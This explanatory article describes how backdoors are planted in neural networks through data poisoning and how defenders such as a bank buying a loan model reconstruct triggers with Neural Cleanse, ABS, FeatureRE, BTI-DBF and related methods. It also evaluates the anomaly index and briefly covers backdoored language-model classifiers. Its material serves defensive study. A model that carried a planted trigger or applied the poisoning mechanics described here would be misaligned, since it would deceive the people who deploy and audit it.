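# Finding neural-network backdoors by reconstructing their triggers, and why sensitive features in tabular data cause false alarms

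## What a backdoor is, and when the model itself must be searched

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure fits to examples with known answers. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has planted in such a network. When an input contains a certain change, called the trigger, the network gives the answer the attacker chose. On every other input, it behaves like an untampered network. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a US street sign classifier that classified stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on signs without the sticker fell by less than 1%.

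In an image, the trigger is typically a patch of pixels. In a table row, it is a set of fixed values in certain columns, and it can look ordinary because real customers may have every one of those values.

### A loan model with a hidden rule

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The model takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs approve or refuse. A dishonest company can build in a rule that approves anybody who makes a small, secret change to the application, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount. It can then sell the secret to applicants.

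Such a rule is usually planted through the training data. Suppose the company trains on 100,000 past loans, writes one fixed combination of values into 500 of them, and labels all 500 as good loans. The share of altered rows, here 0.5%, is the poisoning rate. Training then fits the weights to both the real connection between applicants and repayment and the false one between the combination and approval. "Approve" is the target class, the class the model assigns to inputs that contain the trigger.

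Two numbers measure how well a backdoor attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in the target class. If an attacker adds the trigger to 1,000 loan applications that should be refused and the model approves 990, the rate is 99%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants a success rate near 100% and clean accuracy no worse than that of a model without a backdoor, and both are achievable on tabular data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) attacked models for several public data sets, including one of real loans from the lending platform Lending Club. Changing a single value per row was enough for a success rate of about 100% at low poisoning rates, and clean accuracy barely changed.

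A trigger's success rate matters only as far as it exceeds the effect of the same change on an honest model, though. On a version of the Lending Club data with equal numbers of good and bad loans, honest models reached only 66 to 67% accuracy. A "trigger" that does nothing would therefore score around a third on bad loans, because the model gets that many of them wrong anyway.

### Why a test on clean data passes the model

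Gu and colleagues described how a buyer normally checks a model. The buyer measures its accuracy on held-out labelled data and accepts it if the accuracy reaches an agreed level. An attacker who knows this must make the backdoored model reach that level too. This is possible because a backdoor that responds only to its trigger does not lower accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

The bank's held-out rows come from ordinary applicants, who do not carry the trigger except by chance. Suppose one applicant in a million has the trigger's combination of values. A test on 10,000 rows then has about a 1% chance of including such a person, whose row would change the measured accuracy by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. The model already gets about 3,300 of those rows wrong. Triggers can be even rarer. Pleiter and colleagues built one from three values that were each the most common in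 their column, and confirmed that no clean row contained all three.

Trying combinations at random is no better. The Lending Club table has 68 columns. If each could take a hundred values, there would be about 50 billion ways to fix three of them, and the bank would have to try each on many rows. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for a backdoor built on digital signatures, nobody without the attacker's secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Most experiments use much cruder backdoors, and a search guided by how the model's output responds to small input changes finds those far more effectively than guessing.

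### What the bank has and what it lacks

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) assumes, as does much later work, that the defender has the finished model, a set of correctly labelled samples, and enough computing power to test and modify the model. The bank can meet these requirements, since it knows how some of its own recent loans turned out. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, calls a clean holdout set a standard assumption. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025), which presents a repair method, assumes only "a limited number of clean samples".

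The bank does not know the trigger or the target class, or whether there is a backdoor at all. It also lacks the data the company trained on, so it cannot use defences that examine that data. One of these, Spectral Signatures, records the network's internal activity on every training row and looks for a group of rows whose activity differs from the rest. It worked best of the three defences that Pleiter and colleagues tried on tables, but they point out that it hardly applies to outsourced training, because the attacker will not hand over the poisoned rows.

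The bank can't find the backdoor by inspecting the loan records it sent out, because those are clean and the company altered its own copy. Some attacks don't change the data at all. An attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly, and Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor, for a simple type of network, that requires tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

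The same bank cannot use defences that work during training, because it does not control the training run. It can only use post-training defences, which start from the finished model. Nearly 60% of the defences in the survey by Abad and colleagues are of this kind, while 33% act during training. Abad and colleagues consider this imbalance a mistake, because they think the earlier stages offer more effective ways to stop an attack. Their criticism is fair for a firm that trains its own models, but it does not help a firm that buys them.

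Users who don't outsource training can also be in this position if they download a ready-made network and adapt it to a new task. Gu and colleagues considered this case too, and their backdoored sign classifier, retrained on Swedish signs, still lost 25% of its accuracy on average when the trigger was present. The US intelligence research agency IARPA built its multi-year TrojAI programme around such users. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme inspected finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories, with little or no view of the training data.

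Sometimes the bank should throw a suspect model away. Wang and colleagues list the obstacles to doing so: another training service may be hard to find, the task may be unusual, and a user who has only the model and some validation data cannot retrain it.

### Honest models have weak spots too

Networks that nobody tampered with can also fail on slightly altered inputs. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, by calculation, to make a network get it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". The change is normally calculated separately for each input, and Wang and colleagues use this to distinguish adversarial examples from backdoors. They say that a change made for one image is ineffective on others, whereas one trigger sends inputs of many classes into the target class. For example, an applicant who could query the loan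 model might discover that asking for slightly less money flips the decision on his own file, but that discovery would not help his neighbour.

The distinction breaks down for universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one fixed change v that stays small and still alters the network's answer on most inputs. Writing k(x) for the class that the network assigns to input x, they required

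‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ,

where ξ limits the size of the change and δ is the share of inputs allowed to escape. They found such changes for six image networks, none of them backdoored. With no pixel value moved by more than 10, in images whose largest value averages about 250, a single v changed the answer on 78 to 94% of 50,000 images that had played no part in computing it. They had not asked for any particular class. Yet when they mapped where the altered images went in one of the networks, most had landed in a few dominant classes.

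The same condition describes a backdoor trigger if we replace "k(x + v) differs from k(x)" with "k(x + v) is the target class". An attacker trains a planted trigger into the model, whereas a natural trigger is a small change that pushes most inputs into one class in a model nobody tampered with. The condition does not depend on where v came from, so a search for small changes that work on most inputs can find either kind.

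Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish backdoors from natural weaknesses by secrecy and by the size of the change to the input. Anyone can look for a natural weakness, but their backdoors require a key. For an input of d numbers, their backdoor for simple networks needs a change of about d^ε, with ε small, while naturally occurring adversarial examples need about √d. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 2.5 against 100. Size is therefore a promising clue, at least for inputs with thousands of numbers. The comparison describes growth as d becomes large, so it is of little use for a loan application with 68 columns.

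Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, list evasion (the use of adversarial examples) and backdoor poisoning as separate attacks. The two attacks are distinct for the attacker but much harder for a defender to tell apart, and the best evidence of this comes from TrojAI. Reese and colleagues report that a patch which causes strong misclassification could be either a backdoor or an adversarial example, and that false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. To make the two easier to tell apart, their test team trained the models to be as accurate as possible and to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, which a bank's supplier is unlikely to have done. The competing teams still had to design filters against false alarms, many of which came from plain classification errors.

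### Tables, and the models trained on them

Most of this research concerns images. Over 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images. Tables differ from images in ways that matter for a search. Each column is a feature, and a table can mix numerical and categorical features. Income and requested amount are numerical, each with its own scale and distribution. Home ownership is categorical, with values such as rent, own and mortgage. A common way to feed a category to a network is one-hot coding, which turns a feature with k possible values into k columns of zeros and ones. Each row has exactly one 1 in those columns, so a row with two 1s there describes no possible applicant. Other pipelines number the categories, as Pleiter and colleagues did with the loan data.

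Columns also have no spatial order, so shuffling them loses no information. In an image, neighbouring pixels belong together, which makes a small patch a natural shape for a trigger. A table also spreads its information less thinly than an image does, so one influential column can change many predictions by itself.

A trigger in a table may be out-of-range, with values beyond anything in real data, or in-range. A model learns out-of-range values more easily, but a simple check on incoming applications would catch them. In-range triggers pass such a check but require more poisoning, and Pleiter and colleagues needed rates of up to 3%. Earlier attacks mostly changed numerical columns. *CatBack* (2025) extends them to categorical columns, so a defender cannot search only the numerical ones.

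The data sets that Pleiter and colleagues used illustrate the range. The last column shows the accuracy of four types of model trained without a backdoor.

| Data set | Rows | Numerical features | Categorical features | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover Type (land plots, by kind of forest) | 581,012 | 10 | 44 | 7 | 94–96% |
| Higgs Boson (particle collisions) | 11,000,000 | 28 | 0 | 2 | 76–79% |
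| Lending Club (loans, good or bad) | 588,892 | 60 | 8 | 2 | 66–67% |
| Sloan Digital Sky Survey (star, galaxy or quasar) | 100,000 | 41 | 0 | 3 | 98–99% |

Three of the four model types are neural networks that use attention, which computes how much weight to give each part of the input.

- TabNet works through a row in a sequence of steps, somewhat like a decision tree, and selects which features to use for each row.
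- FT-Transformer turns every feature into a vector and passes the vectors through the layers of a transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models.
- SAINT resembles FT-Transformer but also applies attention between rows, so that a row with missing or noisy values can borrow from similar ones.
- XGBoost is not a neural network: it builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

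### The order of the work

For each class, the bank first looks for a small change that sends most of the bank's clean rows into that class. This is called trigger inversion. Such a change nearly always exists, so the bank must then decide whether the one it found is abnormally small or effective. If it is, the bank next checks for natural causes. For example, a high income should push applications towards approval even in a model with no backdoor.

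If the search finds nothing suspicious, the bank has to decide how much to trust that result, because false negatives are always possible, as Reese and colleagues note. If the suspicion stands, the bank can try to repair the model. Repair lowers clean accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if there was no backdoor, and it may weaken a real backdoor without removing it. The bank therefore measures the repaired model's clean accuracy and checks whether any trigger still works.

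## Searching for a trigger by optimisation

In Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues turned trigger inversion into a minimisation problem. Most later methods keep much of that design but drop one of its assumptions.

### Shortcuts between classes

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class. Moving every input into the region of a single class normally takes a large change, because the change has to outweigh the features that place each input in its own class. A backdoor creates a shortcut, because adding the trigger moves any input into the target class's region, whatever else the input contains.

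Write |T| for the size of the planted trigger and δ(t) for the size of the smallest change that sends all inputs into class t. If t is the target class, Wang and colleagues expect

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i.

If a trigger always works, δ(t) ≤ |T| by definition, because the trigger is itself a change that sends all inputs into t, and the smallest such change can't be larger. The further claim that |T| is much smaller than δ(i) is an assumption. It holds only if the attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice and no other class has a natural trigger of about the same size.

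### The search step by step

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with two sets of numbers. The pattern, Δ, gives a colour for every pixel. The mask, m, gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the pattern overwrites it. Applying the trigger to a clean image x produces

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

Where the mask is 1, the pixel takes the pattern's colour, and where it is 0, the pixel is unchanged. Values in between mix the two, so a pixel of brightness 100 with a pattern value of 250 and a mask value of 0.2 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. The attacks that Wang and colleagues studied use only mask values of 0 and 1, but the search allows values in between so that it can change the mask gradually. With only zeros and ones, an image of 32 × 32 pixels would have 2^1024 possible masks to choose from.

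For a candidate class y, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images, where f is the network. The first term, ℓ, is the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class y. It is close to 0 when the model is sure of y, and 0.69 when the model gives y a probability of one half. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, which is simply the sum of its values, so two half-covered pixels count as much as one fully covered pixel. The weight λ sets the price of a larger mask.

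The search then runs as follows:

1. Choose a candidate class, and start with some mask and pattern.
2. Blend them into clean images and run the model on the results.
3. Calculate how the objective would respond to a small change in each number of m and Δ. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Move all those numbers a little in the direction that lowers the objective.
5. Adjust λ if necessary, and repeat until the objective stops falling.
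6. Record the L1 norm of the final mask as the trigger size for that class.

A fixed λ would make mask sizes hard to compare across classes. One class might end up with a tiny mask that works on 60% of images, and another with a large mask that works on all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the clean images to the candidate class. They lower λ when the success rate is too low, which lets the mask grow, and raise it when the rate is above the threshold, which shrinks the mask. They found that detection did not depend much on the exact threshold.

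Most of the searches used training images, which a buyer such as the bank does not have. Repeating them with half of the test images gave similar results.

### Why every class, and at what cost

The defender doesn't know the target class, so the search has to try every class. The anomaly index then compares each class's mask norm with those of the other classes in the same model. For example, a norm of 15 is unusually small if the others are around 100.

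The search time therefore grows with the number of classes. For a model that recognises 1,283 faces, the search took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total. For the most complicated models in the study, a full scan could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues shortened the search by stopping early, because the optimiser finds a rough answer within its first few iterations and spends the rest refining it. They ranked the face model's classes by mask size after each iteration, and stopped once the top 100 had shared more than half its classes with the previous top 100 for ten iterations in a row. This took 35 minutes. They then completed the search for those 100 classes, and for another 100 drawn at random to show what a normal size looks like, in a further 44 minutes. The whole scan took 1.3 hours and still flagged the target class. The bank's loan model has only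 two classes, approve and refuse, so the search would be quick, but comparing the mask sizes afterwards would not reveal a backdoor. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved that the anomaly index of a two-class model is always 0.67, because two mask sizes lie equally far from their median. Neural Cleanse flags a model only when the index exceeds 2, so it passes every two-class model, backdoored or not. The bank therefore needs another way to judge the search's result.

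### How close the recovered triggers came

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in four of their models using Gu and colleagues' data-poisoning method, with a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. They got two more models from the inventors of the Trojan Attack. In that attack, the attacker designs a trigger to excite certain neurons, the network's internal units, as strongly as possible, and then retrains the model to connect those neurons to the target class.

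| Model | Mask norm, planted | Mask norm, recovered | Recovered as share of planted | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 16 | 12.00 | 75% | 0.81 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 16 | 14.71 | 92% | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% | 0.58 |
| PubFig (faces) | 576 | 171.11 | 30% | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% | 0.12 |

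In the four models with a white square, the recovered trigger was in the right place and looked roughly like the original, though some pixels were missing or off-colour. In the two Trojan models, it was elsewhere in the image and looked different. Yet every recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the weakest planted trigger.

A recovered trigger can work this well without being the original because the objective rewards only the effect on the model and a small mask, not similarity to the attacker's pattern. The model may also have learned the trigger inexactly, so that a slightly different shape or colour works better than the original. The size penalty also removes pixels that contribute too little to the effect. With λ = 0.01, dropping one fully covered pixel lowers the penalty by 0.01, so the search drops it unless the cross-entropy rises by more than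 that. A 24 × 24 square, as in PubFig, has many pixels that can be dropped this way.

With the Trojan Attack, the reconstructed trigger can differ even more from the original. Wang and colleagues think the attack's retraining disturbs neurons other than the ones it targets, which lets many different patterns activate the backdoor. The search returns the smallest pattern it can find.

A recovered trigger's appearance is therefore a poor test of whether the search has found the backdoor, and Wang and colleagues also compared what happens inside the network. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they were on triggered images than on clean ones. The top 1% were enough to activate the backdoor when all the others in that layer were silenced. In the traffic sign model, these neurons had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger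 and 304 with the planted one. In Trojan Square the figures were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1, so the recovered trigger produced only about half the activation of the planted one.

The last column of the table gives a stricter comparison, which takes the top 1% of neurons for each trigger separately and divides the number that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. In PubFig the overlap is 0.78, so the two triggers work largely through the same neurons, even though the recovered trigger is less than a third of the original's size. In the Trojan models, the recovered trigger reaches the target class mostly through different neurons. Removing the neurons it excites may therefore leave the original trigger working. A defender can't check the overlap in advance, because the comparison requires the original trigger.

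### Starting from the neurons

The search can also find a pattern other than the planted trigger. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, trained a backdoored image classifier with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target class, then ran Neural Cleanse from different random starting points. It had a 60% chance of producing a pattern close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of producing one that resembled a wing. Both patterns make the model output "airplane", and the objective favours the planted one only if it is smaller.

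Qiu and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on networks of 19 to 152 layers, with a simple trigger that covered 3.5% of the image. The deeper the network, the less the recovered trigger resembled the planted one. They suspect that deeper networks represent an image more abstractly, which makes it harder to work back to the pixels.

One remedy is to improve the optimiser. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) removes the mask and searches for the pixel changes directly. ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), a method by Liu and colleagues, starts with the network's neurons instead of the input. It looks for neurons that could carry a backdoor, then searches for a trigger that activates them.

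ABS runs the model on a clean image and records the activation of every neuron. It then varies one neuron's activation, holding the others in its layer at their recorded values, to see how the output for each class changes. In Liu and colleagues' example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image, and the output for "car" peaks sharply when the activation reaches about 70. A neuron without a backdoor may produce such a peak on some images, but one that carries a backdoor should produce it on all of them, since the trigger has to work on any input.

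In ReLU networks, these response curves consist of straight segments, so they could be calculated exactly. But the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so ABS samples the curves instead, adding points wherever neighbouring samples don't lie on a line.

ABS chooses candidate neurons by measuring how far each neuron can raise each class's output above its normal value and keeping the smallest increase over all images. It then ranks the neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest increases across classes. A neuron that responds to a feature shared by two classes raises both outputs, so it ranks lower.

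For each of the ten best candidate neurons, ABS searches for a mask and pattern much as Neural Cleanse does, but the trigger must raise that neuron's activation, leave the other neurons in its layer unchanged, and stay small. The search should fail for a neuron that isn't part of a backdoor, because the same parts of an image activate many such neurons at once. If the search finds a trigger, ABS tests it on images not used in the search and records its success rate.

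Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, using one clean image per class. For most of the backdoored models, the recovered trigger worked on all held-out images, and the lowest success rate was 77%. A few clean models also yielded triggers that worked on up to 80% of images.

The best argument for ABS is that it needs little data. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 60 to 73% of models with patch or pixel-pattern triggers when it had all 50,000 training images, and in 7 to 27% when it had one image per class. Liu and colleagues report 98 to 100% for ABS with one image per class. The comparison somewhat favours ABS, because its figures are average success rates of recovered triggers, while those for Neural Cleanse are shares of models. Most of the triggers also covered about 6% of the image, the size at which Neural Cleanse starts to have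 trouble.

ABS is also faster than Neural Cleanse when a model has many classes. On one traffic sign model with 43 classes, ABS took 560 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 30,200. The running time of ABS depends mainly on the number of neurons, so its advantage shrinks when there are few classes. On a 110-layer network with ten classes, ABS took 1,270 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 1,370.

The weak point of ABS is its assumption that a single neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. Liu and colleagues tried to defeat ABS by training models that spread the backdoor over many neurons, but it still found every backdoor once they raised the number of candidates from 10 to 40. Qiu and colleagues, however, found that ABS missed a backdoor that worked nearly 100% of the time and had been planted by ordinary poisoning of 11% of the training data. They concluded that the assumption rarely holds.

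### Triggers without a fixed pattern

The blending formula assumes that the trigger looks the same in every image. A filter that gives photos a yellowish 1980s look breaks this assumption, as does slight warping, because both change each pixel by an amount that depends on the image. ABS can handle simple filters, but *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) offers a more general solution called FeatureRE.

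Their idea is that such triggers vary in the pixels but have a constant effect further inside the network. Split the model into a part A, which turns an image x into a list of internal activations a = A(x), and a part B, which turns these activations into a class. If the trigger works regardless of what the image shows, then some group of activations must settle the answer regardless of the rest. All triggered images should have nearly the same values in that group. Geometrically, they lie on a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of activations:

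H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t},

where m now selects activations instead of pixels, t holds their values, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Wang, Mei and colleagues plotted the activations for six kinds of attack and found that most triggered images did lie close to such a slice, while clean ones did not.

FeatureRE applies the blending formula of Neural Cleanse to the activations. It minimises

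ℓ(y, B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t)).

Searching for m and t alone would be too easy, because the result might be a set of activations that no real image can produce. So FeatureRE trains a second network, F, to alter images, and takes t from the average activations of the altered images. Three limits apply:

- The altered image F(x) must stay close to x.
- The selected activations must vary little from one altered image to the next.
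- The mask may cover only a small part of the activations, 5% by default.

The method alternates between improving F and improving m. It reports a backdoor if the recovered trigger succeeds more than 80% of the time.

In tests by Wang, Mei and colleagues, FeatureRE did about as well as ABS on plain patches and much better on the other triggers. With ten clean images per class, it classified 95% of models correctly when the attack used a different trigger for each image, against 58% for ABS. Half of these models were clean, so guessing would have scored 50%. An attacker who knows the method can train a model to break the hyperplane that FeatureRE relies on, which cut its accuracy to 65%. But that attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87%, which a buyer might notice.

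*UNICORN* (2023) generalises the approach by learning a transformation from pixels into a space where the trigger is simple. The defender therefore does not have to decide beforehand whether to look for a patch, a filter or a warp.

### Separating out the benign features first

All these methods try to describe the backdoor directly, although the defender knows nothing about it. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from clean data, which the defender does have. Its method, BTI-DBF, first finds the activations that the model uses to classify clean inputs correctly, then looks for the backdoor in the remaining activations.

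With A and B as before, and y now standing for the correct class of a clean image, they look for the mask m that minimises

ℓ(y, B(a ⊙ m)) − ℓ(y, B(a ⊙ (1 − m))).

The defender first finds a mask over the model's activations such that the model answers correctly from the activations inside the mask and wrongly from those outside it. The defender then trains a generator to alter images slightly, keeping the activations inside the mask the same while changing those outside it as much as possible. Neither step uses a candidate class. Finally, the defender feeds the altered images to the model and checks which class it predicts most often.

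This removes the class-by-class scan. BTI-DBF took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, where *UNICORN* took more than 20 times as long. Xu, Huang and colleagues also retested the older methods on ten models per attack, five times each, and counted how often each found the right target class:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
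| Blended (faint image over the whole picture) | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Label-consistent (poisons only target-class images) | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet (warping) | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| IAD (a different trigger for each image) | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| BppAttack (coarser colours) | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

With ten classes, guessing would be right 10% of the time. The figures for FeatureRE are hard to reconcile with those of its inventors, who detected 18 of 20 WaNet models and 19 of 20 IAD models using the same type of network, the same data set and fewer clean images. In the same retest, the repair based on FeatureRE reduced the success rate of both attacks to below 1%, which is odd because the method had usually picked the wrong class. A team that retests a rival's method may not tune it as well as its own. No figure in the table should be given much weight until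 someone outside both teams has reproduced it.

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that BTI-DBF can miss the plain patch, the oldest type of trigger. It attributes this to the formula for the mask, which does nothing to keep the mask small. The optimiser can get correct answers from the activations inside the mask by filling the mask with ones, which leaves no activations outside it to search. *BAN* therefore adds a penalty on the L1 norm of the mask, a term that Neural Cleanse already used.

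Xu, Liu and colleagues' own method, BAN, multiplies the network's weights by factors slightly different from 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. The errors spread over the classes in a clean model but concentrate in the target class in a backdoored one. They report that BAN's detection rate is about 10% higher on average than BTI-DBF's, with less computing time.

### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

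Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a benchmark. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack against seven defences, including Neural Cleanse and three others that also reconstruct triggers. In the TrojAI programme, three teams used trigger inversion over 17 rounds. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion quite effective in certain scenarios, which covered more than half of the programme's data sets.

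Newer methods often combine elements of older ones. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after an outside company has adapted them to a task. Like Neural Cleanse, it searches class by class and compares the results, but it uses no mask and can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. It needs no labelled data from the task, only about 1,000 unlabelled images from elsewhere. *InverTune* (2025), also for CLIP, keeps the mask and pattern and runs the search on the model's internal representation of images. The search usually converges within a few hundred iterations.

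Text requires a different kind of search because words cannot be blended. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) builds candidate triggers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps the best at each length. It penalises tokens that are naturally associated with the target class. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several such searches on language models trained to classify text. Some older methods recovered a one-token trigger in some models but not in others. The paper's new method had a much larger lead over them on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

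Researchers also disagree about how exact the recovered trigger needs to be. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), researchers long cared more about identifying the target class than about matching the trigger, partly because inexact triggers were good enough for repair. Once the class is known, even retraining with random images as triggers brings the attack success rate below 30%. The paper nevertheless argues for recovering the trigger precisely. In the six cases it lists, the attack success rate after repair rises with the recovered trigger's distance from the original, though only from 0.04% to 2.60%.

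*REFINE* (2025) proposes a defence that does not use trigger inversion, because recovering the exact trigger is difficult. In the paper's tests, BTI-DBF reproduced a patch trigger well, but its reconstruction of a blended trigger differed greatly from the real one, and using BTI-DBF to clean inputs worked poorly.

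## Deciding whether a recovered trigger is abnormal

Trigger inversion produces a trigger for every class of every model, even one with no backdoor. The trigger's success rate does not help the bank judge whether the trigger is abnormal, because Neural Cleanse adjusts λ until almost every trigger works. In *CLIP-Inspector*'s tests of Neural Cleanse, the recovered triggers worked on 99.3 to 99.6% of images, whether the model was clean or had one of four kinds of backdoor.

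Mask size is more informative, but no fixed size separates target classes from other classes in every model, so Neural Cleanse compares the classes of a single model with one another. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) reports that masks were generally larger for images of 96 × 96 pixels than for images of 32 × 32, for both target and other classes.

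### The anomaly index

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the mask norms of a model's n classes, and let M be their median, the middle value when they are in order. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance from M:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − M|.

The anomaly index of class i is

|xᵢ − M| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant converts the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by 1/0.6745 = 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. An index of 2 therefore means a class lies about two standard deviations from the median.

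Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large masks, because a large mask means the class is hard to reach.

Suppose a model has seven classes with these mask norms (the numbers are invented):

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 | Class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask norm | 2.1 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
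| Distance from median | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Anomaly index | 4.83 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.46 |

The median norm is 6.4. The distances from the median, in increasing order, are 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3 and 4.3, so the MAD is 0.6. Class 1 has an index of 4.3 / (1.4826 × 0.6), or about 4.8, and is the only class with an index above 2.

With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, class 1 would be only 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, because its own small norm lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation. One extreme value barely changes the median and the MAD. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) gives the number of arbitrarily wrong values that both can withstand as (n − 1)/2, rounded down, which is three values out of seven, one out of three, and none out of two.

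The index can exaggerate small differences when all the masks are nearly the same size. If the seven norms were 6.30, 6.39, 6.40, 6.40, 6.41, 6.41 and 6.42, the MAD would be 0.01, and the first class would get an index of 6.7 for a mask less than 2% smaller than the median. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which presents an attack on spiking neural networks, ran into this problem because its attack often makes the masks alike. It therefore sets the MAD to at least 5% of the median. In the example, that would raise the MAD to 0.32 and lower the index to about 0.2.

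### How the index did in its first test

Wang and colleagues scored each model by the index of its smallest mask. All six of their backdoored models scored above 3, while the clean versions scored below 2. In every backdoored model, the target class had a smaller mask than any other class.

The index was less reliable at identifying the target class. It flagged the target class in all six models, but it also flagged 23 other classes in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. The shortened search reduced the 23 false flags to 9 and barely changed the target class's index, from 3.91 to 3.92.

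Wang and colleagues reply that the extra classes are not a problem in practice. These classes are more vulnerable than the others, so the user benefits from the warning, and repairing them too lowers accuracy by less than 1%. This is a good answer for a user who wants a safer model, but it is less helpful to a bank that wants to know whether its supplier tampered with the model, because a vulnerable class is not evidence of tampering.

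Chance could account for the number of extra classes, but it does not explain why the clean version of the same model had no class beyond the threshold. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, which would be about 29 of the 1,283 classes in YouTube Face. Mask norms may not follow a normal distribution, however, because they cannot be negative, and Wang and colleagues note that their distribution is lopsided.

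For the same reason, the probabilities they attach to the index need care. In a normal distribution, 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the centre, and they infer from this that a model with an index above 3 has a backdoor with a probability of more than 99.7%. But that probability also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have one, and a test flags all 10 along with 5% of the clean models. It then flags about 60 models, of which only 17% have a backdoor.

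The first test included too few clean models to establish how often they exceed the threshold. There were only five (the two Trojan models share one clean original), and even if 45% of clean models exceeded the threshold, all five would pass about one time in 20.

Qiu and colleagues later tested the index on four large networks, each trained with and without a backdoor on CIFAR-10 and on the traffic signs. The threshold of 2 separated the backdoored model from the clean one in only one of the eight pairs. Both models scored above 2 in two pairs and below it in the other five. The index classified 9 of the 16 models correctly, about what guessing would give, even though the triggers were simple patches.

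Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) argue in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that a class with strong features of its own can look extreme even in a clean model, much as a class that depends on one influential column can in a table. In a backdoored model, such a class can look as extreme as the target class, which then no longer stands out. They therefore penalise the trigger search for using features that the class normally has, and one of their detectors adds this penalty to Neural Cleanse.

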